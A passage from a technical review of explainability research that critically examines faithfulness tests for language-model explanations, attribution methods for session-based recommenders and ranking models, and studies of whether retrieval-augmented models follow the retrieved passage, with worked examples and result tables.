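The paper's text gives a failure rate of up to 14 per cent for reconstruction on e-SNLI, but the highest value in its table is 9.7 per cent. Counting only the inputs that the researchers could rebuild does not explain the gap, because they rebuilt just 39 to 45 per cent of the e-SNLI inputs, and the failure rates among those are 17 to 24 per cent.

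Which set-up does better also depends on the test. Separate models fail the insertion test more often than joint models in every comparison in the table, but on ComVE they fail the reconstruction test much less often. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that no set-up is consistently more faithful and that the field needs several kinds of test.

They concede several limits. An edit can shift the model's attention elsewhere, as described in the first section. They expect this to be rare when words are added rather than deleted, but did not check. An explanation may also omit the insertion and still name other factors that contributed. A low failure rate may only mean that the editor was poor at finding revealing insertions, and even a perfect result would not prove a model's explanations faithful.

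### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs only with one another. A model could produce its answer by one internal process and its explanation by another, and the two could still agree. On this view, consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

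Their alternative, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It estimates the contributions with Shapley values, scales them so that their absolute values add up to 1, and averages them over the words of the output. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists of contributions, which is 1 when they are proportional. For example, suppose three words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation. The similarity is (0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06) / 0.46, or about 0.46. A low value suggests that the answer and the explanation draw on different parts of the input.

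CC-SHAP needs no edited inputs, but it takes about four minutes per example. Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that it also measures self-consistency, though they think it comes closer to the model's inner workings. It has the weaknesses of Shapley values described in the previous section. Two processes can also give the same words similar weights but use them differently.

They also ran the existing tests on 11 open models, using 100 examples for each of five tasks. On ComVE, 86 per cent of explanations from the chat version of LLaMA 2 7B passed the counterfactual test, but only 19 per cent passed the reconstruction test. For Falcon-7B, 22 per cent passed the counterfactual test and 95 per cent passed the reconstruction test. GPT-2 did no better than guessing on ComVE, yet all its explanations passed the reconstruction test. This supports the objection, since a model that largely ignores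 its input can look perfectly consistent.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) defend the counterfactual test in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. They argue that if inserting a word changes the output, the model's reasoning depends on that word in that context, and researchers can check whether the explanation reflects this. Examining a model's internals is not guaranteed to reveal its reasoning either, they add, because an earlier method for detecting what a model "knows" from its activations often picked up unrelated features.

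Both sides have a point, but about different test results. Passing the test shows little beyond consistency, while failing it shows that the explanation left out something that affected the prediction, which is useful to know whatever the test is called.

### Using probabilities as well as labels

Siegel and colleagues find two faults in the test. First, a model can pass every time by repeating its whole input as the explanation, since this always includes the inserted word. Second, the test only detects changes of label. If an insertion raises a label's probability from 49 to 51 per cent, it can count as decisive, while one that raises it from 1 to 49 per cent may not count.

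Their version measures the shift in the model's probabilities as half the sum of the absolute changes across all labels. In one example, the model judges whether horses pulling a carriage are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" lowers the probability of neutral from 75.0 to 4.9 per cent and raises that of contradiction from 23.6 to 94.4, while the third label stays at 0.1. The shift is (70.1 + 70.8) / 2, or about 70 percentage points. The researchers then correlate the size of the shift with whether the explanation mentions the insertion. Repeating the whole input in the explanation no longer improves the score, because the explanation then mentions unimportant insertions as often as important ones.

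The two versions rank datasets differently. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it answers before explaining. ECQA is another set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Dataset | Label changed but insertion not mentioned (%) | Correlation between shift and mention |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3 | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1 | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0 | 0.172 |

ECQA scores best on the original measure and worst on the new one. Its explanations tend to repeat large parts of the question, so a word's appearance in an explanation is weak evidence that the word mattered.

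The correlation also has a weakness, because its value depends on the share of insertions that change the label, as Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) show in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*. Suppose explanations mention 80 per cent of the insertions that change the label and 20 per cent of those that don't. If the two kinds are equally common, a simplified correlation that considers only whether the label changes is 0.60. If only 1.4 per cent of insertions change the label, as happened with one model on ComVE, the same mention rates give a correlation of 0.17.

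They address this by asking each model for explanations of different lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. They then measure how well an explanation's mentions of insertions distinguish those that change the label from those that do not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rare label changes do not distort this score, and it also works for commercial models because it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

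### Whether larger models explain themselves better

The 2025 study tested 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Within a family, larger models gave more faithful explanations, and every measure of faithfulness rose with accuracy on the tasks. Parcalabescu and Frank had found no trend with size, but they did not rule one out, and they tested far fewer models on only 100 examples per task.

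The trend is encouraging, but it could arise even if models don't report their own reasoning accurately. Siegel and colleagues point out that, on common-sense tasks, an accurate model may well reach its answer for the reasons people would give. If its training also taught it to write explanations that people find plausible, these will often describe its reasoning correctly. These tasks don't test the cases that matter most for oversight, in which a model's real reasons, such as bias or deception, would displease its users. The insertions are also single adjectives and adverbs, so the test can miss a word that only adds a second sufficient reason for the answer.

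*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) extends both versions of the test to eight open models that answer questions about images. An image editor removes one object from the image, such as a backpack, in place of adding a word to a text. The models sometimes failed to mention an object whose removal had greatly changed their answer probabilities, yet mentioned others whose removal had made little difference. Explanations written after the answer reflected these changes in probability better than reasoning written before it.

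In that study, the version that counts only changed answers gave nearly perfect scores, partly because an example passes whenever the answer stays the same. If removing the object changed 10 per cent of answers and no explanation mentioned it, the score would still be 90 per cent. Any rate calculated over all examples has this problem, including the 2023 totals in the table above, so readers also need the failure rate among changed predictions.

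### Revising explanations until they pass

In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) used the counterfactual test to see whether models can improve their own explanations. A model answers and explains its answer, then receives feedback and rewrites the explanation, for up to three rounds. The feedback is either the model's own written criticism or a list of the five input words that mattered most to the answer. Either the model lists these words itself, or they are identified using its attention weights or Integrated Gradients, an attribution method from the previous section.

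They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,000 instances from each of three datasets, with 20 insertions per instance. The table gives, for predictions changed by an insertion, the percentage whose explanation didn't mention it, before revision and after three rounds of revision with words chosen by attention.

| Model | ComVE | ECQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 69.64 → 46.43 | 49.54 → 27.03 | 22.44 → 18.21 |
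| Llama | 72.91 → 60.37 | 42.02 → 24.32 | 59.53 → 34.94 |
| Mistral | 70.33 → 44.39 | 47.03 → 42.03 | 58.93 → 38.49 |
| Qwen | 69.74 → 50.66 | 52.74 → 26.28 | 42.90 → 19.10 |

The average fell from 54.81 to 36.02 per cent. Word lists from the models themselves lowered it almost as much, to 37.23 per cent, while written self-criticism lowered it only to 47.58 per cent.

Part of the improvement is to be expected, because the feedback identifies which input words to discuss and the test checks whether a particular input word appears. Revised explanations were also longer, which gives them more chances to include that word. Length does not fully explain the improvement, though, since written criticism produced the longest explanations and the smallest improvement. Wang and Atanasova used only the original test, which a model can pass by mentioning every input word. Repeating the experiment with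 the correlational version would show whether the revised explanations also leave out words that did not matter.

They report much lower failure rates than an earlier Copenhagen method that guides the explanation with a graph of highlighted words, but caution that the two studies used different insertions and data. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes the graph method, Sun (2026) concludes that no single form of explanation or metric is sufficient for every task.

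Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues' August 2026 comparison, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, gives a further reason not to rely on one metric. They put explanations into prompts as worked examples and measured whether the models then answered more accurately. They used two faithfulness metrics other than the counterfactual insertion test. One averages three checks, including whether questions generated from the explanation can be answered using it. The other tests whether the model switches to a different answer when the explanation is rewritten to support that answer.

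The two metrics disagreed on about half of the explanations, partly because the researchers labelled only the top quarter of scores on the first metric as faithful and set no such quota for the second. Still, the choice of metric affected which explanations went into the prompts.

Choosing the explanations that scored highest for faithfulness raised average accuracy only about one percentage point above the 70.6 per cent reached by random choice, but the effect varied widely. On school mathematics problems, choosing by the second metric raised the accuracy of Llama 70B by 37.1 points and lowered that of Mistral 7B by 40.5. We can learn little from these results about explaining predictions to people, because Dhaini and colleagues took questions the models had answered wrongly and had the models write explanations for the correct answers. These explanations may be useful as examples in a prompt,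 but they do not describe how the model reached its original answer.

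## Explaining recommendations and answers built on retrieved text

The explanations discussed so far concern one text and one label. A session-based recommender suggests items from a visitor's recent clicks, without a long-term profile, and both its input and its output make its recommendations harder to explain. The clicks depend on one another. For example, viewing a phone and then a case may signal something different from viewing them in the reverse order, and a second look at the same phone may add little to the first. The output is a ranked list, so an item can rank first because the model scored it highly or because it scored everything else poorly. Researchers also have no equivalent of the human rationales used for text, because nobody has marked which clicks justify a recommendation.

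### Clicks that depend on one another

Simone Borg Bruun, Maria Maistro and Lioma address dependent clicks in *Feature Attribution Explanations of Session-based Recommendations* (2025). They object that LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give each click its own saliency score and treat the effect of several clicks as the sum of their scores. The figures here come from the earlier version in Bruun's doctoral thesis, *Learning Recommendations from Sparse and Heterogeneous Data* (2024), which Lioma and Maistro supervised. *OrdShap* (2025) makes the related point that many attribution methods assume the features are independent.

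They tested the objection on two public datasets, neither of which contains insurance data, although the insurer Alka hosted the doctorate. Diginetica records product views in an online shop (26,176 sessions after filtering), and 30Music records listening sessions (28,699). Users returned to the same item in 68 per cent of the Diginetica sessions and 39 per cent of the 30Music sessions. The recommenders were GRU4REC, a recurrent network that processes clicks in order, and SASRec, a Transformer. The researchers explained only the top recommendation in each session.

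To measure faithfulness, they removed each click in turn and recorded how much the top item's score changed. The rank correlation compares the order of these changes with the order of the saliency scores, ignoring signs. The attribute correlation compares the values themselves, including their signs. Both run from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

Explanations were usually less faithful for repeated clicks. For GRU4REC on Diginetica, Integrated Gradients had an attribute correlation of 0.35 over a sample of all clicks but 0.18 over repeated clicks alone. The drop was smaller for SASRec, from 0.73 to 0.63. Bruun suspects this is because SASRec also encodes each click's position, which makes two clicks on the same item less alike.

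The results on order look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. When the researchers swapped the two clicks whose order mattered most, the attribute correlation of Integrated Gradients for SASRec on Diginetica fell from 0.95 to −0.13. The thesis does not specify whether the methods rescored the session after the swap. If they did not, the fall shows that SASRec responds to order, but not that the explanation of the original session was wrong.

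### Scoring clicks in groups

Their own method, session-based occlusion, scores dependent clicks together. For each pair of clicks, it first hides the rest of the session and swaps the two. If the swap changes the item's raw score by more than 2, the pair counts as dependent. The method then merges overlapping pairs into one group. It also groups repeated clicks on the same item, unless they already belong to a group.

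The method then removes many random subsets of clicks from the full session. A group's saliency score is the average fall in the item's score over the removed subsets that contain the whole group. Clicks that belong to no group get individual scores in the same way.

Suppose a visitor viewed a phone twice, and either view is enough for the recommender to suggest a case. Ordinary occlusion scores each view near zero, as it did with "artful" and "intelligent" in the film review, but removing both views reveals their effect. If removing both lowers the case's score by 3, and removing them along with a third click lowers it by 5, the pair's saliency score is 4, which includes part of the third click's effect.

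The table compares the method with Integrated Gradients, the strongest of the three existing methods in every case, and with a version of itself that scores each click separately.

| Data and recommender | Rank: Integrated Gradients | Rank: occlusion, single clicks | Rank: occlusion, groups | Attribute: Integrated Gradients | Attribute: occlusion, single clicks | Attribute: occlusion, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
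| Diginetica, GRU4REC | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Diginetica, SASRec | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 30Music, GRU4REC | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 30Music, SASRec | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Grouped occlusion did best throughout, though its rank correlation was only 2 to 8 per cent higher than that of Integrated Gradients. Without grouping, occlusion had a lower rank correlation than Integrated Gradients in three of the four cases.

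However, both correlations measure agreement with the effect of removing clicks, and the new method also works by removing clicks. Removing each group once and using the change as its saliency score would give a perfect 1 on both measures by definition. The comparison therefore favours occlusion, though a different test of faithfulness might not.

One of the thesis's examples is also weaker evidence than it seems. In a session of four clicks, the existing methods gave two dependent clicks negative scores, while grouped occlusion gave the pair a positive one. Bruun infers that the clicks help only in that order. But the printed scores are rescaled to average zero for each method, so a negative score may mean only that a click contributed less than average.

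It is also unclear how well the method would suit insurance, because an insurer may offer only about 15 products and its website sessions mix product views with actions such as reporting a claim.

### Sufficient clicks and whole rankings

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning Method to Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Session-based Recommendation*, look for the smallest set of clicks that is both sufficient and necessary for a recommendation. The clicks are sufficient if they keep the item among the top recommendations on their own, which a saliency score does not show, and necessary if the item drops off the list without them. A session of 20 clicks has over a million subsets, so they train a second model by reinforcement learning to keep or reject each click in turn. This model earns a point for meeting each condition, plus further reward for choosing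 few clicks and for keeping the item near the top.

Success varied with the recommender. On film data, the chosen clicks were sufficient for 92 per cent of GRU4REC's recommendations but only 13 per cent of NARM's. Necessity was easy to achieve. For NARM on baby products, even randomly chosen clicks met that condition 98 per cent of the time. The paper gives two different sufficiency figures, 28.63 and 53.00 per cent, for what appears to be the same recommender on the same film data.

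When the search succeeds, it supports a definite statement, such as "without these two clicks, you would not have seen this item." Session-based occlusion cannot support such a statement, because its scores are averages over many removals. However, occlusion gives every click or group a score, while the search only includes or excludes each click. Occlusion also needs only the recommender's output scores, while the second model that Zhou and colleagues train uses the recommender's internal representation of the session.

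Neither method explains the order of the whole list. Session-based occlusion explains the top item's score, so a click that raised every item's score equally would look important without affecting the ranking. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) explains the ranking itself. It replaces a feature, such as the university a job applicant attended, with a sampled value for all candidates at once, ranks them again and compares the two orders using Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that reverse, all divided by the total number of pairs. If A, B, C becomes B, A, C, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. RankingSHAP computes Shapley values for tau instead of for a single candidate's score.

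The researchers illustrated the difference with an invented hiring model. Meeting the job requirements strongly affects each candidate's score, but it cannot affect the order when every candidate meets them. In that case, RankingSHAP scored this feature near zero, while ordinary SHAP, applied to the candidates one by one, still gave it a high score. RankingSHAP was also the only one of three methods to reveal the model's bias against one university. But in another search, it gave the university more weight for a legitimate reason, because the candidates' grades came from different scales. A high score for the university therefore justifies investigating but does not prove bias.

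On two search benchmarks, RankingSHAP placed the three most important features an average of 0.1 and 0.7 positions from their correct ranks, compared with 2.7 and 24.1 for ordinary SHAP. The ranks treated as correct came from a more thorough estimate of the same tau-based Shapley values, so this test also favours RankingSHAP. Standard benchmarks would help, but *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025) describes them as "significantly underexplored" for recommenders.

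RankingSHAP explains a ranking using the candidates' properties, so it cannot show which of a visitor's clicks mattered or whether their order did. It should be possible to combine the two approaches by removing groups of clicks and measuring the change in the whole ranking, but neither team tried this.

### Separating the factors behind a user's choices

All these methods explain a recommender after training. Another approach is to train the recommender so that its internal representation of a user, usually a list of numbers, is easier to interpret. The representation is disentangled if each number tracks one factor, such as a taste for horror films or a taste for children's films. Watching more horror would then change only the horror number, whereas in an entangled representation it might change both.

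Earlier work on recommenders mostly judged disentanglement from plots. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025), which Lioma co-wrote, measured it for five recommenders on data about films, children's books, CDs and local businesses. No dataset records the true factors behind people's choices, so the researchers used groups of item tags or, for books, readers' bookshelves. A user belonged to a group if at least half of their items did. For each group, the researchers trained a classifier to predict membership from the numbers the recommender used to represent each user.

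Disentanglement is high when each number matters to few of these classifiers. With two groups, a number that matters to only one of them scores 1, one that matters equally to both scores 0, and one with a 90–10 split scores 0.53. Completeness is high when each group depends on few numbers. To measure interpretability, the researchers used LIME and SHAP to find how much each number mattered to each classifier, then calculated how much these patterns differed between classifiers.

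Disentanglement and interpretability rose together, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.95. This is weaker support for disentanglement than it appears, because both measures use the same classifiers and both are high when different groups depend on different numbers, which made a strong correlation likely. No people took part, so the study does not show that anyone finds a disentangled representation easier to understand. Dervishaj and colleagues also caution that an interpretable representation does not necessarily make the whole model or its recommendations interpretable.

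The attempt to reproduce earlier results is more informative. Recommendation accuracy came within about 10 per cent of the published figures on the film data but was up to 43 per cent lower on the children's books. The researchers counted every rating as a sign of interest, whereas the original studies counted only high ones, so these gaps do not show that the original figures were wrong.

The disentanglement scores differed much more. A 2021 study by Nema and colleagues reported a score of 0.745 on the films for β-VAE, a model designed to disentangle, but the Copenhagen team obtained 0.188. The gap remained with other types of classifier, and Nema's team did not release its code.

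Models designed to disentangle were also not reliably the most disentangled. MacridVAE, another such model, gave the most accurate recommendations on all four datasets but had the highest disentanglement on only one. PureSVD, a much simpler method, had the highest on two. The researchers call MacridVAE's representations the most interpretable, but their table supports this in only five of eight comparisons, and on the business data MacridVAE had the lowest LIME-based score. They found no consistent link between disentanglement and accuracy, which counts against the common claim that increasing one reduces the other.

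### Whether an answer came from the document

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers a question using documents retrieved for it. To explain such an answer, one first has to find out whether it came from the documents or from the model's training. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024), another study Lioma co-authored, examined when models follow the document. The researchers suspected that a model is less likely to do so if its training data contained conflicting answers to the question.

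Their dataset has 11,378 question–answer pairs, two for each of 5,689 questions. The 2,500 "static" questions are about facts that nobody had edited in Wikidata, a public database, and the 2,495 "temporal" ones are about facts edited more than once. The remaining 694 "disputable" questions come from controversial Wikipedia articles in which one editor had changed a word and another had changed it back. Edits are an imperfect sign that a fact changes over time, because an editor may be correcting a mistake.

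Each question comes with a passage from Wikipedia. For the static and temporal questions, the researchers also made a second version of the passage with a similar but different answer. If an altered passage names Edward VIII as the father of Elizabeth II, for example, and the model answers "Edward VIII", the name almost certainly came from the passage.

The researchers used semantic entropy to estimate conflict within the model. They sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the uncertainty across the groups. The printed formula averages the negative logarithm of each group's probability, giving every group equal weight. Two equally likely answers therefore score 0.69, while a 90–10 split scores 1.20, even though the second case is less uncertain. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, it could exaggerate conflict when one answer is much more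 likely than the other.

A second measure, the coherent persuasion score, estimates how far the passage shifts the model's output. It compares groups of answers sampled with the passage to groups sampled without it, and averages the differences between their probability distributions. This is similar to occlusion applied to a whole document. The score measures the size of the shift, but doesn't identify which sentence caused it or whether the model adopted the passage's answer.

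The researchers tested versions of Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2 with about 7 billion parameters. The models showed more internal conflict on temporal and disputable facts than on static ones. Altered passages were most persuasive for static facts and for those with few edits. The facts that change most often were therefore the hardest to update, which is awkward for anyone using retrieval to keep a model up to date.

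The persuasion score has a flaw that should inflate the scores for changeable facts. Its average includes pairs of different answers, so a model whose answers vary gets a score above zero even if the passage has no effect. Static facts scored higher despite this flaw, which makes the result more convincing.

Semantic entropy alone did not indicate which answers a passage would shift, so a model's uncertainty is not a reliable sign that it will follow the passage. In the earlier study of noisy text, uncertainty also did not generally indicate poor explanations.

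Lioma's publication list includes another study of how models use retrieved text, *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), with Lovisa Hagström as first author.

Results from synthetic conflicts may not carry over to real ones. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham (2026) looked for the places inside four language models that hold conflicting facts and intervened there. The interventions worked markedly less well on real-world conflicts than on synthetic ones. One likely reason is that attention heads (the parts of a Transformer that combine information from different words) specialised in a single competing fact far more often in the synthetic cases. Pham studied conflicts within a model, not between a model and a document, but the weaker results on real conflicts are a reason for caution about the altered passages in *DYNAMICQA*. Only its disputable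 questions, about 12 per cent of the total, use competing answers that people had actually argued over.
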